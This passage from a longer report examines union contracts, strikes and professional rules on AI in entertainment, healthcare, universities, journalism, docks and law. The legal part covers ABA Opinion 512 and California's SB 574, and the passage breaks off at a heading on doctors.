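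The test probably deters studios for now. Synthetic performers are new to them, audiences may dislike such performers, and no studio will want to be the test case for a small saving. The deterrent is likely to weaken after the first ruling or settlement, because other studios will then know better what they can do and what it will cost. A Tilly tax would not have had that weakness. It would also only have needed to rise with actors' pay, whereas the present test requires the union to win an argument about each film.

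### Voice actors

The replica rules apply to voices as well as faces, but it is harder to show whose voice a replica copies. Video game actors often play monsters or soldiers, sometimes several in one game, in voices that their friends might not recognise. This difficulty became a central issue when SAG-AFTRA's game performers went on strike on July 26, 2024, against companies including Activision, Electronic Arts and Warner Bros. Games. The two sides had already settled most of their other differences, and AI was the main obstacle to an agreement.

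The companies offered AI protections, but the union thought that too few performances would qualify. According to SAG-AFTRA (2025), a digital model would have counted as a replica only if it was "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. The union proposed using the companies' own business records to show who had given the performance, but as of March 2025 the companies had refused. In a chart comparing the two sides' positions, SAG-AFTRA also objected that companies could blend two actors' voices without telling either of them, leaving both unprotected. These are the union's accounts of the offer, but the problem they describe is real, because a blended voice starts as a copy of particular people and ends up close to a synthetic performer.

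While the strike continued, the union offered interim contracts with AI terms to other developers. After nine months, these or a separate contract for low-budget games covered more than 195 games, according to SAG-AFTRA. That gave some members work and showed that part of the industry would accept the terms, though many signatories were independent developers and the largest companies refused to sign. The union also filed a legal complaint over an AI Darth Vader voice in the game Fortnite.

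The union suspended the strike on June 11, 2025, after 320 days, and members ratified the settlement in July with about 95% in favour. Pay rose by 15.17% immediately, with further increases of 3% in each of the next three Novembers. Companies must get consent for replicas and disclose how they will use them. The contract also sets minimum fees for replicas, with a higher rate for a character that generates speech while someone plays the game. The hours an actor would have spent in the studio are a poor basis for this rate, because the character can talk for as long as people keep playing.

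Under the video game contract, actors can suspend their consent to the generation of new material during a strike. The film contract adopted a stronger version a year later, which requires studios to stop generating new material during a strike without being asked.

The union has also tried to bring AI voice companies under its terms. In January 2024 it announced an agreement with Replica Studios that allowed voice actors to license copies of their voices for games. The deal required consent and minimum pay, and let actors opt out of continued use in new works. Later that year the union reached an agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace where advertisers can license replicas of actors' voices for audio advertisements. The actor approves each advertisement and sets a price no lower than the union minimum.

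Some members were angry about the Replica Studios deal. The union had said that affected voice actors approved it, but Steve Blum, a prolific game actor, replied publicly that he knew of no one in that community who had. Others feared the union was helping to build a substitute for their work. The union answered that companies would license voices anyway, and that actors were better off with consent and a minimum fee than with whatever a start-up offered them.

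A replica licence protects the actor who signs it, but not the actor who would otherwise have been hired to record the part. Studios can also use one replica in twenty games in the same week. A minimum fee stops the replica's owner from selling it too cheaply, but doesn't limit how many jobs other actors lose to it. Actors who dislike replicas may feel pressure to license one because their competitors already have.

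*SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) reports that SAG-AFTRA's 2024 television animation agreement contained the union's first AI protections written specifically for voice actors. The 2026 agreement keeps them and adds the improvements from the live-action deal. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports that members had approved it by October 29, with about 95% in favour. It expires on June 30, 2030, the same day as the film and television contract, so the union could threaten to stop both kinds of work at once.

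### The British terms and the musicians' talks

American studios shoot many productions in Britain, where SAG-AFTRA's counterpart is Equity. British actors especially need contracts that protect them, because UK law gives people no general right to control the use of their image. In December 2025, Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to let producers scan them on set. Turnout was 75.1%, and 99.6% of those who voted said they would refuse, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). The vote did not authorise industrial action, but Pact, the producers' trade body, improved its AI offer the following month.

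Equity then treated the American contract as the minimum it would accept. In a statement published by The Canary (2026), the union said its members were determined to get "no less than this new standard achieved by SAG-AFTRA".

The UK actors' union Equity announced a deal with Pact in November 2026, and described the terms as the first collective AI protections in UK film and television. In June, it had agreed AI terms for productions commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. EconoTimes, relaying a report in The Guardian, says performers must give permission for each project and receive payment when producers use their replicas. During a strike, producers also may not use replicas for any use that requires consent. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) quotes wording for this rule that is almost identical to the American version.

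The deal does not explicitly protect performers from AI training, although Equity had asked for informed consent. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reports that the union recommended acceptance to the almost 8,000 members eligible to vote in a ballot from November 16 to 30. If members accept, the agreement will run from January 2027 until the end of 2029. Similar terms in both countries would give a studio less reason to move a production across the Atlantic to escape the rules on replicas.

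The American Federation of Musicians, whose members stopped making records from 1942 to 1944 in an earlier dispute over technology, was also in talks with record labels in autumn 2026. Under a 2024 contract between the major labels and SAG-AFTRA, only humans can count as "artists" or "singers", and a label must get a singer's consent and pay them before it releases a recording that uses their replica.

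Those terms would help a soloist with a recognisable sound more than the violinists who play on other people's records. Few listeners could say whose playing a generated string section resembled, and it may not resemble any one player's. A fee for generated music, or a minimum number of human players on a recording, would protect those violinists better than a right to refuse.

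## What have unions outside entertainment won on AI?

Unions outside entertainment have bargained mostly over how employers introduce AI and what happens to jobs afterwards. Nurses and lecturers have less to license than actors, who can charge for a copy of their voice. The clauses these unions have won fall into five types: notice and bargaining before an employer introduces a tool, human review of its output, bans on layoffs caused by AI, limits on monitoring, and a right to audit the system.

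### Notice and bargaining

The NewsGuild, the largest US union of journalists, negotiates separate contracts with individual news organisations. A clause in its contract with the political news outlet Politico requires the company to give 60 days' notice of AI that would materially affect journalists' duties or lead to layoffs, and to bargain over it. An arbitrator later found that Politico had broken this clause.

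American labour law obliges an employer to bargain in good faith but not to reach agreement, so a clause like this mainly gives journalists time and a chance to change the terms. Tameez (2026) reports in *How the U.S.'s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught* that the union's president, Jon Schleuss, wants publishers to "focus on humans that are telling stories", but a publisher can give notice, bargain for two months and still decide otherwise.

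Universities have often conceded less. The American Federation of Teachers' *AI Toolkit* (2026) collects wording from recent contracts. Brown University "agrees to notify and will discuss" AI policies that affect its postdoctoral researchers' working conditions. It has not agreed to bargain, and the wording does not require it to talk to the union before a policy takes effect. At Oregon State University, a joint committee on generative AI meets once a year unless both sides agree otherwise, so the university could adopt many tools between meetings.

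The most elaborate arrangement is at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and hospital operator. In 2025 it reached an AI agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its nurses, technicians and other staff. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes more than 150 hours of talks in a group set up for the purpose. The main disagreement was over when workers should first be involved. The unions wanted to take part as soon as managers identified a problem that AI might solve. Management said this might not be feasible, because some plans were confidential and managers across the organisation made their own technology decisions. It also wanted to adopt AI quickly to stay competitive.

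Kaiser and the unions agreed to create a task force of five managers and five union representatives. It receives information about planned AI systems, discusses concerns and makes recommendations, which Kaiser can reject. The agreement also calls for more than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers to suggest uses for AI, so it may well speed up adoption. Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, but Kochan is not a detached judge, because before the talks he had presented both sides with a framework for involving workers in AI decisions. The task force's influence will depend on whether its five managers are the executives who decide which AI systems to buy.

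### Human review

Politico's contract requires "human oversight" when journalists use AI to help gather news. Kaiser's agreement begins with a commitment that AI will "complement clinical judgment and professional practice". Either wording lets the employer decide how much output each person must check. An editor who reviews five AI-written summaries an hour may catch most of the errors. If the company raises the number to fifty, the editor still reviews every summary but probably misses more errors. A review clause protects quality only if the reviewer also has enough time and the authority to reject the software's output.

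The contract for librarians, archivists and museum staff at the University of Michigan, quoted in the AFT guide, leaves the use of AI to each employee's "independent professional judgement, expertise, or discretion". Under that wording, a manager would struggle to force a librarian to use a chatbot. But, as under the screenwriters' contract, those who choose to use AI may get more done than colleagues who don't.

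The Danish cleaning platform Hilfr and the union 3F agreed in 2024 that the company is responsible for decisions its algorithms make, such as who gets which job. According to Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), an overview by an EU agency, Hilfr must explain and justify these decisions, and workers can contest them through Denmark's system for labour disputes. The agreement still allows Hilfr to assign work with software.

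### Layoffs and staffing

Eastern Illinois University signed one of the clearest job guarantees in 2026. In a memorandum with the University Professionals of Illinois, it agreed not to eliminate union positions through layoffs "as a direct result of utilizing new or existing GenAI tools and technologies". It also agreed that appointment levels "should" not fall for that reason, which is weaker than the "shall" used for layoffs.

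The word "direct" could make the clause hard to enforce. Suppose an AI tutor takes over much of the work in introductory courses, and a year later the university cuts three lecturers while running a budget deficit. The university would blame the deficit, and the union would have to show that AI caused the layoffs, using records that the university mostly holds. The university can also shrink its staff without layoffs by leaving posts empty when people retire, so the clause protects current staff much better than the people who would have applied for those posts.

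The City University of New York's contract protects positions by requiring the instructor of record for every course, in a classroom or online, to hold an instructional staff title. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it applies however a vacancy arises, so the university can't let software be the only teacher of a retiring lecturer's course. The clause doesn't stop the university from enlarging the class or having AI do the marking.

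Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract on October 26, 2026 that covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners and runs until October 2029. Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, reports that it includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, intended "to protect staffing ratios and nurses’ clinical judgment". Staffing was a major issue in the talks because the hospital was treating more patients, and they were older and sicker. Eleven days before the ratification, 99% of those voting had authorised a strike.

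The hospital's owner, Allegheny Health Network, already uses AI cameras to watch patients, according to PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news outlet. The software is meant to alert staff about 45 seconds before a patient falls, and the cameras extend the reach of nurses who monitor patients remotely. A hospital could use such a system to make patients safer or to assign each nurse more patients.

Suppose a ward has 30 patients and one nurse for every five, so it needs six nurses. If cameras and automatic note-taking let each nurse look after six patients, the hospital could manage with five nurses and save a salary. A fixed ratio removes that saving, much as the screenwriters' rule on rewrite fees does for an AI draft. The hospital can still buy the cameras, but it needs a reason other than cutting nurses. Of the clauses discussed so far, a binding ratio does the most to weaken an employer's motive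 to race, and it doesn't require anyone to prove why a job disappeared.

Other nurses have won AI terms too. Fortune (2026) reported that a tentative deal in February 2026 for more than 4,000 nurses in the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system included AI safeguards for the first time. Nurses at Sutter Davis Hospital in California won a say in how the hospital introduces new technology such as AI, according to National Nurses United's *Davis nurses approve first contract*. That protects nurses less than a staffing ratio does if the hospital has already decided to use the technology to cut staff.

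American dockworkers have won the most, though their contract is about physical machines. The International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, and automation was the last big obstacle to a settlement. The six-year contract that members ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. Port operators can still introduce partly automated machinery, such as cranes that make some movements without a driver, under terms that protect dockworkers' jobs.

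A ban is easier to police at a port than in a newsroom, because a crane costs millions of dollars and is in plain view, while an editor can open a chatbot in a browser tab. The contract also covers the big container ports along the whole coast, so a terminal in Georgia that obeys the ban does not lose business to a fully automated one in Virginia. A newspaper publisher that signs a strict AI clause, however, still competes with websites whose writers have no union.

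### Monitoring and audits

Limits on monitoring often only require employers to tell workers about it. According to the summary by Kochan and colleagues, Kaiser's agreement commits the company to "timely communication about any new monitoring technologies". Kaiser may then install them, although the unions can raise concerns in the task force.

Italian unions had more leverage in 2018, when they negotiated with Partesa, a drinks distributor owned by Heineken, over a smartphone app that tracked drivers and responded to their conduct and emotional state. Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues explain in *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors* that Italian law allows monitoring tools only for certain purposes, such as safety and productivity, and that a union or works council (an elected body of employees) must approve them first. Partesa couldn't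 start using the app without the unions' consent, so the unions could ask for something in return. Once unions approve an app, the employer can use it for the agreed purposes.

A right to audit would let a union examine how an AI system works and check whether the employer has described it accurately. The AFT guide points to such a right in the union's own model contract, which local branches can propose in negotiations. The contracts it lists as recent wins grant weaker rights. Heartland Community College in Illinois, for example, must disclose information about AI "including vendor contracts, intended functions, data collection protocols" when a faculty committee asks. This would show the committee what the supplier promised, but it wouldn't let anyone test the software on old essays to see whether it marks some groups of students down. The committee can only make recommendations about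 what it learns.

Two European agreements come closer to an audit. Under a 2019 deal with the British union GMB, the delivery company Hermes let the union carry out health and safety assessments after incidents and point out where the company's algorithms had put drivers at risk. This gives the union a real power to inspect, but only after something has gone wrong. A German company agreement described by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a political foundation, creates an AI ethics board to oversee compliance. Such a board's independence depends on who appoints its members and whether they can see the system itself.

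### A refusal in Ontario

Unions in Ontario's public sector are asking for most of these protections. The Canadian Union of Public Employees wants a ban on emotion and facial recognition, human control of AI systems, and contract language to stop employers from giving its members' work to AI. In its bargaining guide, the union argues that no single AI clause can do all this, and that local branches should revise whole contracts over several rounds of talks.

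Another union, the Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU), made a more modest request, asking 57 hospitals for notice whenever they anticipated using AI. The case went to interest arbitration, in which a board writes the disputed terms of a new contract. The contract covers 14,000 allied health and paramedical staff, and the union raised about 20 issues besides wages. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that a three-member board chaired by Colin Johnston rejected the AI proposal on August 17. The board saw no need to change the contract's existing article on technological change because its wording was already broad enough to cover changes related to AI.

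OPSEU can quote the board's reasoning if a hospital later introduces an AI system without notice and says that the old article covers only machinery. But the proposal the union lost would have given it more rights, because a hospital may anticipate using AI long before it makes a change that the article covers. A trial that alters nobody's job might never count as such a change.

Arbitration probably hurt the union as well. Ontario's hospital workers cannot legally strike, so their contract disputes go to arbitration instead. Interest arbitrators generally try to reproduce the contract that free bargaining would have produced, which makes them slow to grant a new kind of clause that few employers have accepted. The Pittsburgh nurses could threaten to strike, while OPSEU had to persuade an arbitration board that the old wording was inadequate. OPSEU can try again when the contract expires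 on March 31, 2027.

### How common are AI clauses?

Nobody has a full count of the AI provisions that unions outside entertainment have won. For *Negotiating Tech*, an inventory that the UC Berkeley Labor Center maintains, Kresge (2025) reviewed more than 500 American union contracts and took technology provisions from over 175 of them. These figures don't show what share of contracts cover AI, because the inventory collects useful examples and some of them are long-standing provisions on technology in general.

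Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that about two-fifths of 1,634 union members surveyed in 2025 said their contract had at least one provision on software that manages or monitors workers. About 18% reported three or more. The share was 54.5% in the Service Employees International Union, to which the Allegheny nurses belong, and 17.9% in the National Education Association, a teachers' union, though each figure is based on fewer than 200 people. Members don't always know what is in their contracts, and Equitable Growth groups "don't know" answers with reports of no provision. The questions covered monitoring and automated management, so a clause about AI-written articles might not have counted.

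The usual figure for Europe is that 20% of services unions have an agreement covering AI. Eurofound repeated it in September 2025, but the survey behind it dates from May to September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Brunnerová and colleagues surveyed officials from unions affiliated to UNI Europa, the European federation of services unions. They received 90 responses to this question, so the 20% represents about 18 unions. 69% had no such agreement and 11% did not know of one. The survey defined AI loosely enough to include ordinary software for managing staff remotely.

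The same study found that 42% of the unions were in talks about AI. UNI Europa's *New studies show 42 per cent of trade unions are already negotiating* (2024) presented all of these unions as bargaining, but the study also counted discussions that were not collective bargaining in the strict sense.

The European share has probably risen since. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026) found many more AI clauses in a second set of agreements, gathered in 2025, especially in Spain and Italy. The new Italian clauses often name a particular technology, such as chatbots in call centres. Eurofound reports that the proportion of company agreements in France that mention AI doubled between 2018 and 2023, but an agreement can mention AI without limiting it.

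Low union membership limits how many workers union contracts can protect in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 9.9% of American wage and salary workers belonged to a union in 2024, with rates of 32.2% in the public sector and 5.9% in the private sector. If two-fifths of union members have a contract clause on automated management or monitoring, those members make up about 4% of wage and salary workers.

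Union membership in Europe is a poor guide to how many workers a contract protects. Roughly one employee in ten is a member in France, compared with about two in three in Denmark, yet French agreements cover nearly everyone because the state extends many of them to employers that never signed. Across European countries, collective agreements covered 60% of workers in 2017, down from 70% in 2000, according to a UNI Europa report summarised in *EU: collective bargaining in decline in many countries*. A European union that wins a good AI clause can therefore protect many workers who never joined it, while most American private employers have no union contract that could include such a clause.

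## What must lawyers do when they use AI?

Lawyers in the United States may use AI for nearly all of their work, as long as they check what it produces and take responsibility for it. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) compares several states and concludes that "State bars are not banning AI". Unlike the dockworkers' union, which bargained over whether employers may use certain machines at all, legal regulators have mostly let each lawyer decide whether to use AI, and their guidance covers how to use it.

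### Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued the best-known guidance, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. It applies the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states use as a template for their own, to generative AI. Many states cite the opinion as a baseline, according to Internet for Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026).

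The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what each AI tool they use can do and where it fails. They don't have to become engineers, but they have to keep learning because the tools change quickly. They must also check the output as closely as the tool and the task require.

Some AI products keep what users type and learn from it, so they could reveal one client's confidential information in an answer to somebody else. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering that client's information into such a tool. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough, because the client has to understand the risk.

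Lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI if the client asks, and must raise it themselves if, for example, the output will influence an important decision in the case. They need not disclose every use. West Virginia's disciplinary board goes further and advises lawyers to get written consent before they use AI for a client.

Lawyers also owe courts a duty of candour, so they may not make a false statement to a judge or leave one uncorrected. AI programs sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and quotations, so a lawyer has to confirm that each cited case exists and supports the argument. Courts have sanctioned many lawyers who did not check their citations.

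A firm's partners and managers have the duty of supervision, so they must set a policy on AI and train their staff to follow it. California's guidance, revised in 2026, adds that junior lawyers must not follow a supervisor's instruction to use AI in a way that breaks their own professional duties. This right to refuse is much narrower than that of screenwriters, whom a studio cannot require to produce scripts with ChatGPT. A law firm can require a junior lawyer to draft with it if the use is otherwise proper.

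A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill for writing prompts and checking results, but not for the hours that AI saved. Lawyers generally can't charge clients for learning a tool that they will use across their practice. The ABA also warned that charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable if AI makes the job much faster.

### AI agents

Formal Opinion 512 mainly concerns programs that respond to a prompt and then wait for the next one. AI agents can plan and carry out a series of steps with little human direction, such as reading a client's emails, drafting a reply and sending it. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Best Practices* (2026), the full text of its Formal Opinion 2026-01, lists false output as the main risk of generative AI and "unsupervised errors with real-world consequences" as the main risk of agents.

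The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) says in its introduction that AI "recontextualizes" lawyers' existing duties, and that these duties apply equally to a lawyer working alone and a large firm. The opinion does not create new duties for the use of AI agents.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more specific. Lawyers must not let an AI agent give legal advice or decide questions of legal substance without meaningful supervision, and they must not let one file documents or communicate with a court on its own. The more a system can do by itself, the more oversight the lawyer has to provide. This makes agents less appealing, because much of the time they save comes from nobody having to watch them.

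Florida may forbid some uses outright. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a draft opinion under which AI agents should never negotiate claims or take depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before a trial. A committee was due to vote on the draft in the second week of December 2026, with a final vote likely in spring.

### Which rules are binding?

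ABA opinions are only persuasive, as the law firm Katten notes in *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*. But lawyers who ignore Formal Opinion 512 can still break their states' binding rules, which contain the duties it interprets. A lawyer who cites invented cases in a filing has probably broken the rule on candour, even in a state that has published nothing about AI.

Licensing regulators also publish much advice that is not in itself binding. Most states that have addressed AI have done so through ethics opinions, which have "persuasive but not always disciplinary force", according to LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). In Georgia, however, an advisory opinion on any subject becomes binding if the state's Supreme Court reviews and approves it, as the State Bar of Georgia's *Formal Advisory Opinion No. 24-1 Issued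 Pursuant to Bar Rule 4-403* (2026) explains.

California is trying to move its AI guidance into its formal rules for lawyers. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court, which has the final say over those rules, told the State Bar to consider doing so. The bar's committee on professional conduct published a first draft in March 2026. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would have required a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output", which, taken literally, included even an email about the time of a meeting.

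After public comments, the committee softened the draft in June. The State Bar of California's new version calls for professional judgment in all uses of AI, but requires verification only of cited legal authorities. It also drops a sentence that would have required lawyers to tell clients when AI posed a significant risk or materially affected the cost of the case. Lawyers would instead have to keep evaluating what they should tell the client.

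None of this has taken effect. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the amendments as open for a third round of public comment until January 12, 2027. *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (Dent, 2026) points out that they change only the comments attached to the rules. In California these comments help lawyers interpret a rule, but the bar cannot discipline anyone for breaching a comment alone. Even if the court adopts the amendments, they may therefore do less than LawSites suggests by calling them "part of the enforceable rules".

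The state legislature moved faster with Senate Bill 574, which was signed on September 30, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify AI output, and no court paper may contain a citation that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified. Lawyers must also disclose to the court any use of generative AI in documents they submit. Because ordinary legal research software now contains generative AI, that disclosure may soon appear on nearly every filing and give judges very little information.

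The law also seems stricter than the ABA on confidentiality. It bars lawyers from entering confidential information into a system unless the system limits access to the lawyer and people the lawyer has authorised, who must have a duty to protect the information. The text makes no exception for clients who consent.

Its most disputed sentence forbids lawyers to "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI, a phrase the law does not define. *California SB 574* (Fraser, 2026) calls the rule sweeping and says it raises significant questions about how far lawyers may use AI. The law firm Holland & Knight reads it more narrowly. In its view, reported in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), AI can still help with research, drafting and reviewing documents, while the lawyer stays responsible for the legal judgment. That reading fits the rest of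 the law better, because rules for verifying AI drafts would have little point if lawyers could not use such drafts.

| Document | Issued by | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Opinion 512 | American Bar Association | Advice |
| Practical Guidance | State Bar of California | Advice, revised in May 2026 |
| Amended comments to the conduct rules | State Bar of California | Proposed |
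| Senate Bill 574 | California legislature | Binding from January 1, 2027 |
| Formal Opinion 2026-01 | Alabama State Bar | Advice on how binding rules apply |
| Opinion on AI agents | Florida Bar | Proposed |

Lawyers who practise in several states have to follow each state's version of the rules. A New York City Bar Association committee has called for a national framework within the ABA's Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Each state would still have to adopt the framework separately.

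### How much checking is enough?

In May 2026, the National Law Review article *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* criticized the ABA's advice on verifying AI output. Under the ABA's Opinion 512, a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer has had good results with it before. The Mississippi Bar copied this passage into its Ethics Opinion No. 267 and told lawyers to "trust but verify".

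The article objects that past experience is a poor guide when suppliers keep changing their products. It also notes that Opinion 512 itself cites a Stanford study in which legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time.

Those figures are at least two years old, and current tools probably do better, but checking is still necessary at lower error rates. If a tool invents one citation in every hundred, a brief with 30 citations has about a 26% chance of containing at least one invented case. A lawyer could easily file three clean briefs in a row, decide that the tool was reliable, and then file a fourth that cites an invented case.

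The article similarly faults the ABA's advice on contracts for not telling lawyers to consider the stakes. The ABA suggests that a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if the summaries of a smaller sample prove accurate. Suppose the tool misses an important clause in 1% of 500 contracts. A lawyer who checked a sample of 50 would find no mistakes about 60% of the time, yet about five contracts in the whole set would have faulty summaries. Whether that matters depends on what is in those contracts.

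A defender of the ABA could answer that the opinion gives "generating ideas" as an example of a task that needs less checking, and a bad idea does little harm if the lawyer rejects it. Reading every contract would also cost some clients more than the errors would. The article ends by recommending that lawyers verify "according to risk", which is close to the ABA's position. The article seems right about citations, where a check takes minutes and a mistake can ruin a case. California's committee drew a similar distinction when it limited its express duty of verification to legal authorities.

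### What the rules do to the gain from AI

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a motion, a formal request to a judge. With AI, the lawyer can produce a draft after an hour of writing instructions. Filing it unread would save nine hours, but spending four hours checking the citations and arguments reduces the saving to five. The duty to verify therefore cuts the time saved almost in half, and would eliminate it if checking took nine hours.

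The rules on fees then determine who gets the remaining five hours.

| Arrangement | Client pays | Lawyer works | Lawyer earns per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, hourly billing | $3,000 | 10 hours | $300 |
| AI, billing for actual time | $1,500 | 5 hours | $300 |
| AI, flat fee reduced to $2,000 | $2,000 | 5 hours | $400 |
| AI, flat fee unchanged | $3,000 | 5 hours | $600 |

Under hourly billing, the client gets the whole saving. A lawyer with enough clients to fill the five free hours still earns $3,000 for ten hours of work, while one without enough clients loses $1,500. A lawyer who secretly billed ten hours for the motion and spent the five free hours on other paid work would make $4,500, so lawyers have a large incentive to break the rule against charging for saved time.

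The billing rule may speed up the adoption of AI wherever firms compete on price, because it makes lawyers who avoid AI look expensive. A client who compares firms will find one charging $1,500 for the motion and another charging $3,000. For a lawyer whose clients never shop around, the rule may instead slow adoption. The duty to verify doesn't speed up adoption in this way. It makes AI less profitable for everyone who obeys it, and it protects careful users from careless ones, provided that somebody catches the careless ones.

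Flat fees give lawyers a much stronger reason to adopt AI, but the guidance on them conflicts. The ABA warned that a flat fee may be unreasonable if it stays the same when AI speeds up the work. Virginia's Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 of November 2025 does not require lawyers to reduce a flat fee merely because AI made them faster, as long as the fee is reasonable overall. California suggests that lawyers consider flat fees for predictable work and set competitive rates that reflect the time saved.

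Learning a new tool also takes time that a lawyer usually cannot bill. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that delegates of the New York State Bar Association, a voluntary body, approved new AI guidelines on October 31, 2026, and that the association has told lawyers not to charge for time spent learning. If learning takes 40 hours, the lawyer in the example gives up $12,000. If the flat fee stays the same and the lawyer has enough other work, each motion brings in an extra $1,500, so eight motions recover the cost. A lawyer who bills honestly by the hour might never recover it without winning more clients or raising the hourly rate.

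The duty of competence could eventually require lawyers to use AI. At present they must understand the technology but don't have to use it. But the ABA considered it conceivable that lawyers will one day need AI to do certain tasks competently, and the Alabama State Bar expects AI to "evolve into an actual standard of basic competence". If a program can search a million documents for evidence that a human team would miss, a client could fairly complain about a lawyer who refused to use it. The same rule that slows careless adoption now could later make abstaining a breach, which is a problem for anyone who hoped that professional rules would let lawyers abstain together.

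### AI without a lawyer

Bar guidance does not apply to software companies that sell legal advice, but bans on the unauthorized practice of law can. Every US state has such a ban, which broadly forbids people without a law licence from giving legal advice tailored to someone's situation or representing that person in court. In many states, violating the ban is a crime.

These rules can apply to lawyers too. In an example from the Alabama opinion, a law firm puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions from possible clients. The firm's lawyer may be responsible for unauthorized practice if the chatbot gives specific legal advice without disclosing that it is not a lawyer, and nobody reviews its answers. Oregon's bar issued an opinion on chatbots for new clients in 2026 and warned that disclaimers may not address all the risks, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on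 Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026).

The ban also applies to free help from humans. Upsolve, a New York non-profit, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help people sued over debts fill in a one-page form, on which defendants tick boxes to answer the claim. Defendants who don't respond usually lose automatically, even if they owe nothing. This advice would have counted as practising law, so in 2022 Upsolve and a Bronx pastor who wanted to volunteer sued the state's attorney general, arguing that the ban violated their freedom of speech.

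A federal judge agreed and blocked the state from enforcing the ban against them. In September 2025 an appeals court overturned that order. It accepted that the ban restricted speech, but held that the judge had applied too strict a test, and sent the case back to be reconsidered under a test that is easier for the state to pass. Upsolve's volunteers are people, but the case matters for AI because if a state may stop a trained pastor from explaining a simple form, it can presumably stop a company from charging for a chatbot that does the same.

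DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In early 2023 its founder abandoned a plan to have AI advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, and said that state bar officials had threatened prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, later took action against the company on different grounds, alleging that it had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its chatbot did so unless it had evidence. Under the settlement, which became final in 2025, the company can still sell legal software that it describes accurately.

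England regulates less of the legal market. Anyone may give general legal advice, but only authorised people and firms may do certain work, such as conducting a court case for somebody. Garfield, an AI-based firm, needed authorisation because it helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority approved it in 2025. The system asks the client to approve each step and does not propose case law, where the risk of AI making things up is high. Named solicitors remain accountable for its work, and the firm must carry insurance.

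### Do these rules protect clients or lawyers?

Critics say that bans on the unauthorized practice of law protect lawyers' incomes and leave poor people without help. The second criticism is strong. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. For a tenant facing eviction, the only alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. Advice that is right nine times in ten would be poor work from a lawyer, but it could still be much better than missing the deadline to respond.

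The charge that lawyers are protecting their income is weaker in Upsolve's case, because lawyers don't lose fees when software helps people who can't pay them. It is more plausible for wills, simple divorces and small business contracts, where customers can pay a lawyer but could use software instead.

The argument for protecting clients is that people without legal training may not notice when an AI answer applies the law of the wrong state, and a missed deadline or a bad admission can be impossible to undo. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and can lose their licence for serious failures, but a chatbot subscription may offer neither protection. Under the draft Florida opinion, lawyers should warn clients that their chats with an outside AI service may not be privileged, so an opponent might obtain them. Bad advice can also burden other people. Carolino notes that Robert Buckland,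 a former British lord chancellor, has urged judges to use costs orders against "AI slop" from people who represent themselves.

These are good reasons to regulate AI legal services, but they don't justify a ban on all services run by non-lawyers. A complete ban applies the same rule to a tick-box form and a murder trial. It also affects companies that openly offer legal help the most, since anyone can ask a general-purpose chatbot the same question. The conditions on Garfield seem a better model, because they address the risks of invented cases and unaccountable advice while letting the service operate.

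Garfield's approval leaves the complaint about access unresolved, though, because Garfield helps people who are owed money, and Upsolve wanted to help people who are sued over debts. If AI makes it cheap to file debt claims while the law still restricts cheap help with answering them, more defendants will need a lawyer they can't afford.

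## What must doctors do when they use AI?

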